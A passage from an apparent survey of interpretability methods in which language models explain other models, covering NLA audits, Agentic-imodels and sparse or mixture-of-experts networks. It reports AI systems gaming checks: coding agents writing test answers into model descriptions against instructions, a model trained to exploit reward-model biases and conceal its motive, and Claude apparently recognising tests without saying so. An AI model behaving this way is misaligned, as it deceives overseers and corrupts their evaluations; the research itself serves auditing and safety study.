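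The edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment avoided naming the desired answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to Claude's activation. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change. However, Claude's answers in this setting depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour on the public version of the model.

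Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal link between the state and the answer. They question Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' suggestion that the state is a belief about rewards, because a representation of the task's instructions would respond in the same way.

In other cases, independent evidence supported an NLA's explanations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before Claude began to use it, as if the model had taken the user for a native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

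In another test, a calculation tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which traces how SAE features influence an output, supported this account. These case studies show that an NLA can point researchers towards a correct finding, but they don't measure how often its suggestions are wrong.

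### Results in audits

Anthropic has also tested whether NLAs help an automated auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, find the motive behind a model's odd behaviour. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because invented research documents in its training data listed this as a reward model preference. It had also learned to conceal its motive.

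According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. It had no access to the training data in either case. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and found explanations describing the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases.

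The improvement is large in relative terms, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the underlying idea of reward models. NLAs helped the auditor find the motive but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found.

NLAs have also suggested that Claude recognises tests without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of cases, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and below 1% for real conversations. A case counted if the explanation of any of 50 sampled tokens referred to a test, so the percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled.

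Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It went up when they pushed Claude's activations towards awareness of testing, and it tended to go down when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results. Either way, Claude distinguishes tests from real use, which may be useful for a developer to know, but the NLA's wording is justified only if the state is a belief.

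Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report when asked. Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or a student's native language from a piece of writing. Under almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read an NLA's explanations of Qwen's activations than when it read the writing. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the writing alone, so a stronger model could have found this information without an NLA.

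### States without a ready description

The successful audits all involved things with familiar names, such as Russian, a reward or a test. The hidden motive in the auditing game had a name too, because the documents that created it discussed biases in reward models. An NLA might do worse with a state that has no ready description in English.

Suppose the second number in the four-activation example tracks a distinction the model uses but English has no word for. If the verbalizer leaves it out, the explanations are still "legal text" and "recipe", and the FVE is still 0.8, as high as any of the Claude NLAs reached. A reader would have no sign that anything was missing. If the verbalizer instead describes the distinction with the nearest familiar idea, such as "cautious tone", the reader would believe the model was being cautious.

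Training could also turn ordinary words into a code for the second number, because conveying it would improve the reconstruction. The verbalizer might write "contract" when the number is 1 and "statute" when it is −1, and use "soup" and "cake" in the same way for recipes. The reconstructor could then rebuild all four activations exactly, for an FVE of 1. A person would take these words for details of the text, and many of those details would be wrong. An independent reconstructor that treated "contract" and "statute" alike would still score 0.8, so replacing the reconstructor would reveal that there was a code but not what it meant. In one of Dingeto's template experiments, a code similarly used the wording for a fact that the model had not yet read, so the words could not have been a report of that fact.

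Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour) may be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other methods can detect it. The researchers call the concern speculative and report that it has not been an obstacle in their audits so far. But an audit would normally miss a state that the NLA failed to describe, unless another method found it.

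Denamganaï found one such omission with a linear probe. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï ran the models again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. The probe could detect the hint's effect from the activations, but the NLAs' explanations never mentioned the hint. A lack of vocabulary can't explain the omission, because "the hint caused the answer" is plain English.

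An NLA's explanation may omit information that contributes too little to the reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing found that during the first 100 rounds of training, explanations became more informative about a book's period and about the method Qwen3-8B used for a maths problem. After that, the explanations became less informative about both, while the reconstructions kept improving. An omission is therefore weak evidence that the state was hard to put into words.

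To isolate the effect of vocabulary, researchers could train a model to treat two groups of nouns differently. In one version the groups would be animals and tools, and in the other they would be random lists. If a probe could detect both distinctions equally well and both affected the activations equally strongly, any difference in how well the explanations conveyed them would come from the random groups' lack of a name.

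Researchers can train a linear probe to detect a state without naming it, as long as they have examples with and without it. But they have to suspect that the state exists before they can collect those examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value NLAs mainly because NLAs can suggest what to look for.

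## Models redesigned so that a language model can read them

In the studies so far, a language model had to make sense of whatever equation, program or network the researchers gave it. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, published Agentic-imodels, a system that instead keeps rewriting a prediction model until it predicts well and a language model can answer questions about it from a short printed description.

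The aim was to build better tools for AI agents that analyse data. Most statistical software presents results for people, often as graphs, which agents may find hard to use. The system also shows that when simulatability for a language model becomes a goal, the search can raise the score by simplifying the model itself, changing its description, or both.

### The search loop

Each candidate is a Python program that can fit itself to a table of data, make predictions and print a description of what it has learned. A coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, improves the program in a loop:

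1. The agent edits the code to try a new idea.
2. It fits the new version to 65 datasets and measures the prediction errors.
3. It also fits the new version to small artificial datasets. GPT-4o then answers questions about each fitted model after reading only the printed description.
4. The agent records both scores and starts again.

Singh and colleagues instructed the agent to invent new kinds of model instead of adjusting known ones, and to keep going until someone stopped it. Nine runs produced 467 working models, which they compared with 16 existing methods. They ranked all 483 by error on each dataset, then averaged each one's ranks and divided by 483 to get its accuracy rank, where lower is better. The interpretability score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly.

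### The 200 questions

The tests fall into six categories:

| Category | Tests | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which input matters most? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What does the model predict for this input? |
| Sensitivity | 32 | How much does the prediction change if one input rises by 1? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Which value of an input would produce this prediction? |
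| Structure | 28 | Can a reader compute a prediction in ten operations or fewer? |
| Complex functions | 37 | What does the model predict when the data contain thresholds or interactions? |

The coding agent worked with 43 of these tests, drawn from all six categories. Singh and colleagues held back the other 157 to check the finished models. The inputs are called x₀, x₁ and so on, so GPT-4o can't guess an answer from the meaning of a name, the way the language models in Poché and colleagues' experiments could. So any effect of familiarity on these scores has to come from the form of the description.

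One of the examples in the paper uses ridge regression, a version of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. The artificial data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise, and a third input, x₂, has no effect. The fitted model prints

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

GPT-4o has to say what the model predicts for x₀ = 2 when the other inputs are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and GPT-4o gets it right. But it fails the inverse question, which gives a prediction of 8.50 and asks for the x₀ that produces it. With the other inputs at 0, the answer is (8.50 − 0.01)/2.98 = 2.85. (The paper gives 2.18, for which the printed equation predicts only 6.51. It would predict 8.48 if x₁ were 1, so the paper probably misstates one input.)

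Singh and colleagues think this is because the equation contains the necessary information but is hard to work backwards from, whereas a decision tree lists its possible predictions at the ends of its branches. Unfamiliarity can't be the cause, since linear equations are among the most common notations. Only a quarter of all the models passed this test.

The amount of calculation mattered too. A test that asked for the most important input was passed by 97% of the models, but only 24% passed one that required a prediction from twelve active inputs. The details of a question can also change the result greatly. In the development set, 87% passed a test that asked which inputs have a negligible effect, while in the held-out set the pass rate was 7% on tests that asked for the one input with no effect.

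### Scores of ordinary and evolved models

Among the ordinary models, linear regression had the highest interpretability score on the held-out tests, at 0.69, and a small decision tree scored 0.66. Both predicted rather poorly, with accuracy ranks between 0.60 and 0.82, where lower is better. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per input, scored about 0.49 for interpretability. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, had the best accuracy rank of the ordinary models, at 0.16, but an interpretability score of only 0.17.

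Singh and colleagues highlight ten evolved models. Six of them are:

| Model | Accuracy rank | Score | How it predicts | What it prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | Bent lines, corrected by an EBM | One linear equation |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 0.71 | Blend of two tree-based models and a linear one | A short equation |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | One curve per input, corrected by a random forest | Slopes and short tables |
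| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | Boosted decision trees | A short equation |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 0.78 | One bent line per input | Slopes and short tables |
| SmartAdditive | 0.62 | 0.73 | One stepped curve per input | Slopes and short tables |

HingeEBM is nearly as accurate as TabPFN, and its interpretability score is more than four times as high. It contains an EBM but scores 0.71, while an ordinary EBM scores 0.49. The score therefore depends heavily on what a model prints, and a model can become more "interpretable" without its computation becoming simpler.

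### Why an additive model scores low

People usually read an additive model such as an EBM from graphs, one for each input. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024), 57 people rated the mental effort that such graphs required, and a simple formula based on the number of kinks could predict their ratings. A curve made of hundreds of small steps can look smooth in a graph, but as text it becomes hundreds of lines of numbers.

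Length was already a problem in an earlier study, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024). An additive model that predicted deaths from pneumonia took up 43,592 tokens as text, more than GPT-4 could then accept, but its longest single graph took only 2,345. When the researchers gave GPT-4 one graph at a time as a list of values, it read 64 of 75 points correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. Many of its mistakes were on graphs whose values had many decimal places.

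Bordt and colleagues also ran a small mechanism test, in which they swapped the effects of being male and female in an additive model of who survived the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the predicted chance of survival, and called this counterintuitive. It also followed the printed values when the researchers turned the curves of a model of iris species upside down. These are only two examples, and Bordt and colleagues describe their evidence as far from conclusive, but the results suggest that even a 2023 language model could follow an additive model in manageable pieces.

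The EBM's printout may also have left out information needed to answer the questions. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o as the reader, the scores of the EBM and TabPFN fell to about 0. Singh and colleagues say such drops often occurred because GPT-5.4 correctly declined to answer when the description lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. To the extent that this explains the low scores, a more familiar notation would not have raised them.

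HingeGAM and SmartAdditive are also additive and score 0.78 and 0.73, so the additive structure itself isn't the obstacle. Their descriptions are short by design. HingeGAM limits each input's line to a fixed number of bends, and both models print a single slope wherever a curve is nearly straight. Most of the difference in score from the EBM therefore probably comes from the length and completeness of the text.

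Familiarity may still contribute. The paper's sample printouts from HingeEBM and a version of SmartAdditive are both headed "Ridge Regression", although neither model is a ridge regression. A language model will have seen that heading above many simple equations and may read the text below it as a simple equation too. Singh and colleagues did not test whether the heading affects the score. To test this, one could print the same numbers under "Ridge Regression", under "Model 7" and under no heading.

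Singh and colleagues also ran the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader. This time the agent favoured linear models and small decision trees, and the best score was 0.73, against 0.69 for ordinary linear regression. Both kinds of model are among the most familiar in statistics, but they are also short and complete, so the result fits either explanation.

### Simple descriptions of complex models

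In eight of the ten highlighted models, the agent designed the printed description separately from the part that makes predictions. HingeEBM's printed description, for instance, shows one straight line in place of each bent line and leaves out the EBM that corrects the remaining errors.

To illustrate this, Singh and colleagues fitted HingeEBM to data in which the effect of x₂ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. The model printed approximately

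y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

The printed slope for x₂ is about right above zero but much too steep below it. At x₂ = −2, with the other inputs at 0, the printed equation gives about −3.2, but the function behind the data gives −0.6. The printout would mislead readers about the model as well as the data, because HingeEBM's unprinted part captures the bend and its own prediction should be near −0.6.

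SmartAdditive fits a straight line to each curve and calculates R², the share of the curve's variation that the line accounts for. The original version prints the line's slope only if R² is above 0.90 and the input has some importance. Otherwise, it prints a table. A later variant lowers the R² threshold to 0.70.

The choice of threshold can matter a lot. Suppose a model has learned the function

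y = 2 × max(0, x − 3)

and x is spread evenly between 0 and 6. The output stays at 0 until x reaches 3, then rises by 2 for every unit. The best straight line through this curve is y = x − 1.5, with an R² of 0.8. A threshold of 0.90 would lead to a table, but a threshold of 0.70 would lead to a slope of 1.

| x | Function | Printed line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
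| 6 | 6 | 4.5 |

At x = 3, the line gives 1.5 and the function gives 0. The line also implies that raising x from 1 to 2 increases the output by 1, when the function's output doesn't change. If x were the dose of a drug and y a side effect, the printout would not show that doses below 3 do not cause it.

The scoring steers the search away from such mismatches to some extent. If a question asks for the output at x = 3 and the correct answer comes from the fitted model, GPT-4o will answer 1.5 from the printed line and fail the test.

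This protection has gaps. For some questions, the correct answer comes from the formula that generated the artificial data instead of the fitted model, so a description can pass by matching the formula. Other questions are only about whether the output goes up or down, and the line gets that right for any large enough increase. TeacherStudentRuleSpline and DualPathSparseSymbolic may also avoid the check. Singh and colleagues describe both as using larger models to predict in batches and displaying a short equation. If the short equation also handles single queries, the test compares the equation with itself.

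The biggest gap is that the reading tests use artificial data, while the accuracy tests use 65 separate datasets. HingeEBM adds its unprinted EBM only when the bent lines leave enough variation unexplained. On simple artificial data there may be little to correct, so the printout can be nearly exact. On messier data, the unprinted part may contribute much more to the predictions. Neither score measures how much it contributes, but researchers could test this by comparing each printed equation's predictions with the full model's on the 65 datasets.

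A model can be readable without leaving out any of its mechanism. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) use a language model to write short Python rules, such as conditions that indicate a high income. The resulting model makes each prediction by adding up the weights of the rules that apply, so the rules and weights are the whole mechanism. The median number of rules was between 4.5 and 13.5, depending on the settings. On tables of data, the method made fewer errors than most older rule-learning methods. Replacing all the names in the data with meaningless labels raised its average error from 22.7% to 23.8%, so familiar names helped the language model write slightly better rules.

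### Models that recited the answers

Singh and colleagues told the coding agents not to write answers to the test questions into the descriptions. The agents could see the 43 development tests, and some wrote the answers in anyway. Such a description could score well even if it contained no information for GPT-4o about how the model worked.

Some models, most of all those from Codex at its highest effort setting, did well on the development tests but much worse on the 157 held-out tests. When Singh and colleagues read these models' descriptions, they often found memorised answers. After excluding the models with the largest drops, they calculated a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores, though this exclusion would tend to raise the correlation. The scores reported above for the evolved models come from the held-out tests, so memorised answers can't explain them.

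But the held-out questions belong to the same six categories, so a description could suit them and be of little use for other kinds of question. A printed slope, for example, is ideal for questions about the effect of raising an input by 1. Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the questions from the agent in future. Poché and colleagues, whose top-scoring "explanation" also gave away the answers, recommend including a deliberate leak in every evaluation as a baseline. If the leak outscores every real explanation, the score isn't measuring what it should.

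### Agreement between readers

To check whether the scores depended on GPT-4o, Singh and colleagues had two other language models repeat the tests on 41 of the models. GPT-5.4's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83, and Claude Haiku 4.5's at 0.85. GPT-5.4 was stricter and Haiku more lenient, but with both, the evolved models still offered better combinations of accuracy and legibility than the ordinary ones.

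This rules out a quirk of GPT-4o as the main reason for the ranking. But the three readers, like the judges that rated MARICL's formulas, may share a bias from similar training, such as a preference for descriptions that resemble textbook equations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer, as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 do.

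A common developer isn't necessary for this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The study did not identify the cause, which could be shared training or something else.

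The correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 measure only how similarly two readers rank the models. Two readers would also agree perfectly if both answered every question correctly, so researchers would have to compare their wrong answers question by question to find out how much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes. A more varied panel would also help. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the errors of the strongest models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models.

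### Results in data analysis

A description that is easy to question may also be useful in practice. Singh and colleagues tested this with *BLADE* (2024), a benchmark of research questions from published studies, each with a dataset and analyses by independent experts. Four AI agents analysed 13 datasets with standard statistical tools, and then with a package of ten evolved models as well. GPT-4o compared their work with the experts' and gave marks from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. The average marks were:

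| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Scores rose on all 13 datasets for three of the agents and on 12 for Copilot with Sonnet. The best agent gained the least, partly because it had less room to improve. Agents built on the newest models might gain even less.

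Drawing an agent's attention to a package doesn't fully explain the gains. In two control conditions, Singh and colleagues used the same prompt but pointed the agents to one of two existing packages, one of which provides the EBM. This raised or lowered the two Copilot agents' average marks by at most 3.4%. For Codex, it accounted for up to 2.8 points of the 8% gain.

On a dataset about mortgage lending, HingeEBM's printed coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and the mark for Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. On another dataset, agents could use the coefficients to report the direction of an effect, not only whether it was statistically significant.

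The gains may be smaller than reported, for two reasons. First, GPT-4o marked the analyses, and the search had optimised the descriptions for GPT-4o to read, so it may have favoured analyses based on them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a language-model judge may be biased, though they expect the experts' analyses to make its task easier. Second, the agents received a guide to using the evolved models, and the guide itself may have contributed to the gains.

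A higher mark doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion either. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), including Singh, tested whether Codex could reliably tell a real pattern from noise when analysing 11 real datasets. In six of them, the evidence for a positive conclusion was weak, even though a single run might have reached one. Printed coefficients could make this worse. HingeEBM's sample printout gives no margin of error, so an agent reading it can't tell whether a small effect is real.

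Singh and colleagues did not test whether people can read the evolved models and leave that question to future studies. The short equations would probably help people too, since participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment made fewer mistakes when a model required fewer operations. But the equations could also mislead people about thresholds. A person who has only the printout can't run the full model on a few inputs and compare the results with the printed equation, as a coding agent can.

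## Which architectures and reasoning formats score as interpretable

A model like HingeEBM can raise its interpretability score by printing something simpler than what it computes. Some researchers instead try to make the computation itself easier to follow. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a design intrinsically interpretable only if changing the part people read also changes the output. HingeEBM's printed equation fails this test because editing it would not change the predictions.

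Researchers now often use language models to describe or rate architectures and reasoning formats. A design may then score well because it works more simply, or because a language model can describe it more easily.

### Networks with few connections

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

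Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a language model could describe when a single weight matters. They compared two sparse models with two dense ones:

1. Set one weight to zero and record how much the model's predictions change at each position in a text.
2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
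3. Have a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write 100 short Python functions that try to pick out these positions.
4. Test each function inside the network and keep the best one.

In the test, the weight stays on only where the function returns "true". The score uses cross-entropy (CE), a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE_on) / (CE_off − CE_on)

Here CE_on is the normal model's cross-entropy, CE_off is the cross-entropy with the weight off everywhere, and CE_f is the cross-entropy with the weight on only where the function returns "true". The researchers call the same calculation the inverse when the weight is on only where the function returns "false".

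score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A weight counts as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75 and the function returns "true" for no more than half the positions. A function that picked positions at random would score at most about 0.5.

In the sparse model trained on Python code, for example, the function for one weight checks whether a token is "import" or "from". Keeping the weight on only at those tokens restores all the lost performance, and keeping it on only at other tokens restores none.

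Fluent wording can't raise this score, because no language model judges the description. For one weight in the dense model Pythia-70m, Gemini wrote a function that checks for five characters, including the comma and the full stop, and named it "technical and structured delimiters". The score depends only on the function, so the more sophisticated-sounding name doesn't affect it.

A function might still fit only the text it came from. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the chosen functions on one new sample of text, and then on ten more. In the stricter test, a weight's average score had to pass reliably. The percentages of nonzero weights that passed were:

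| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With one new sample, 17 to 35% of weights in the sparse models passed, compared with 5 to 9% in the dense ones. The stricter test lowered every rate, but the dense models' rates fell proportionally more.

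The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they share the same architecture and training text. The code model's rate may be higher partly because Python repeats a small set of keywords, which a short function can easily list.

### Simpler mechanisms and easier descriptions

There is a good reason to think that sparsity gives each weight a simpler job. Suppose x₁ is 1 when a token is a digit, x₂ is 1 when it is a quotation mark, and a small network has to pass both signals on as y₁ and y₂. A sparse network can keep them on separate paths:

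u = x₁, v = x₂
y₁ = u, y₂ = v

A dense network can mix the signals and then separate them again:

p = x₁ + x₂, q = x₁ − x₂
y₁ = (p + q)/2, y₂ = (p − q)/2

The two networks give the same output for any given input. In the sparse network, the weight from u to y₁ matters only for digits. In the dense network, the weight from p to y₁ matters for both digits and quotation marks. With thousands of signals, no short description could cover everything that one dense weight affects.

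The dense network is as transparent as the sparse one, since every step can be inspected, but its individual weights are a poor unit for describing how it works. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, similarly warns that people who try to understand a network from its raw weights can miss important connections and notice ones that never matter on real data.

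The sparse code model also contains structure that a neuron label would miss. One of its neurons responds mainly to numbers, so "detects digits" would be a natural label, but the pipeline's functions for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits.

The score also depends on the language available for the description. One weight in the code model helps it avoid closing a quotation too early. When the functions could check only the current token, the best score for this weight was −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a quotation. When the functions could also look back up to eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83, although the weight's effect in the network hadn't changed.

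Even the richer functions can't express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so a weight with that role would count as uninterpretable although a person could describe it in a few words. The share of interpretable weights also differed by up to about 30 percentage points when the researchers replaced Gemini as the explainer with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the order of the four networks stayed the same.

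Several controls could help show whether a network scores well because its mechanisms are simpler or because they are easier to describe. Researchers could let the functions use grammar or the output of trained classifiers, and see whether dense models then score as well as sparse ones. They could rewrite a sparse network as an equivalent dense one, as in the example with digits and quotation marks, to measure how much of the score depends on the layout of the weights. They could also test a sparse network with random weights, since label scores for trained and random networks can overlap.

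Another difficulty is that weights in the sparse models tend to have larger effects, which are easier to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still did better in comparisons between weights with effects of similar size. But the dense models had very few weights with large effects, and the sample from Pythia had none.

### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

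Researchers also look for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. OpenAI's team found them by pruning, which removes as much of the network as possible while still performing the task well. Drori (2026) repeated the work in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, which also look interpretable. But some of these circuits did not match what the full model was doing.

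Drori tested pruning on a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and on a nonsense version in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible task took a circuit of about 10 units, and the nonsense task took only about 30, with over 95% accuracy. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model was already doing the task that way.

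A third task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori pruned the network on sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits nearly always failed when both names had the same gender, as they would if they chose the pronoun that did not fit the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time on these same-gender sentences, so it must have used a different method.

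An intermediary could describe such a circuit perfectly and still mislead its readers about the model. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The scores for individual weights are less vulnerable to this problem because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switch off one weight at a time and leave the rest of the network in place.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models save computation differently. Some of their layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, has 32 experts in each such layer and uses four per token.

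*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared MoE models with dense ones without using a language model to judge them. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, using between 1 and 64 neurons. With a single neuron, the classifiers were often nearly perfect on MoE models but struggled on dense ones. They also did better on OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, than on a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

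These results can't come from a language model's preference for certain descriptions. But two features of the method may favour MoE models. Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer for the best result, which gives an MoE model more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens.

Language models came in at the next stage. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a label for each expert from the 20 passages in which the expert had its largest effect, along with the words it promoted most. Gemini then used the label to judge which of 20 new passages activated the expert. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision (the share of "active" answers that are right) with recall (the share of active passages found):

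F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The main results give label scores only for experts, so they don't show that MoE models are easier to label than dense ones. They do include a useful check on the labels of 30 experts in OLMoE. The researchers used the labels to generate sentences in which an expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to that word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select that expert at all 80% of the time.

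### The same experts with different evidence

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, show how much an expert's score depends on what the explainer receives. They had Claude Sonnet 5 describe the experts in gpt-oss-20b from several kinds of evidence, and GPT-5.6 Luna use the descriptions to predict when each expert was active. The mean F1 scores were:

| Evidence | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Frequent tokens, used as a list without a language model | 0.30 |
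| Frequent tokens, summarised by the explainer | 0.35 |
| Frequent pairs of tokens, summarised | 0.42 |
| Passages with the highest router scores | 0.42 |
| Passages with the largest effects, plus promoted words | 0.38 |
| Passages grouped by SAE feature | 0.49 |

The next-to-last row is the method of Herbst and colleagues. RouterInterp, in the last row, picks the 45 SAE features that most influence whether the router chooses a given expert. For each feature, it gives the explainer passages where the feature fires and the router chooses the expert, and passages where the feature fires but the router doesn't choose the expert.

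The experts and the router are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the evidence and how the explainer used it. Descriptions based on token pairs tended to be too narrow and missed many cases, while those based on whole passages tended to be too broad. Grouping the passages by feature helped because many experts handle unrelated things. For example, one responds both to instructions in the C programming language and to names of spices and herbs.

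On OLMoE, the method of Herbst and colleagues scored only 0.31 in Lasy and colleagues' evaluation, although most of its labels had scored above 0.8 in the original study. The two evaluations used different language models, and Lasy and colleagues' test was also harder. Half of the passages in the original test were positive examples, so always answering "active" would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15% of the passages positive, so the same strategy would give an F1 of 0.26. They also told the scoring model to reject matches based only on a shared token. If two architectures were compared using scores from these two papers, the difference would mostly reflect the tests.

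The papers also reach different conclusions about what experts do. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Lasy and colleagues grouped the 20 features most predictive of each expert by meaning and found about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 for a random assignment. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from having one specialty. Both descriptions could be partly right if an expert has its strongest effects on one kind of text but usually processes more varied text.

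Descriptions that score higher can also be harder to read. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 lengthened the average description by about 90 tokens but raised the score by only about 0.03. A description that has to list many unrelated uses may predict the router's choices well but give a reader little sense of what the expert is for.

### Ratings of logistic regression

The studies so far tested whether a description could predict something about the network. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, GPT-5.4, rate explanations of four types of prediction model: logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. The explanations came from five standard methods, including SHAP and LIME, which list how much each input contributed to a prediction, and DiCE, which lists changes to the inputs that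 would alter it.

GPT-5.4 gave each explanation eight scores from 1 to 7. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, scored highest on transparency and faithfulness. On transparency, its average was 1.57 points above the neural network's, 1.09 above the random forest's and 0.94 above XGBoost's. On faithfulness, it led by 0.59 to 0.81 points.

The type of model mainly affected GPT-5.4's ratings of transparency, or how well an explanation revealed the model's workings. It accounted for an estimated 28.3% of the variation in those ratings (ω² = 0.283), compared with 5.6% for faithfulness and at most 1.9% for each of the other six scores, which included clarity and overall interpretability.

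The prompt named the type of model, for instance "The ML model is Logistic Regression". Textbooks routinely call logistic regression interpretable and neural networks black boxes, so GPT-5.4 could have based part of its rating on the name. The paper's example prompt contains a DiCE explanation, which lists three sets of changes that would reverse a prediction about a telephone customer. Such a list doesn't show the inner workings of any type of model.

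But the architecture's name can also be relevant. LIME approximates a model with a simple linear one, an approximation that fits logistic regression better than a neural network. So a judge could reasonably trust the same LIME output more after learning that the model was a logistic regression.

Researchers could help separate the effect of a model's reputation from that of the explanation itself by showing GPT-5.4 the same explanation labelled "Logistic Regression", "Neural Network" or not at all, and then keeping the label while changing the explanation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues didn't run this test, but they found that a few words of framing can change the ratings a great deal. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and the role alone had an ω² of 0.711 for perceived simplicity.

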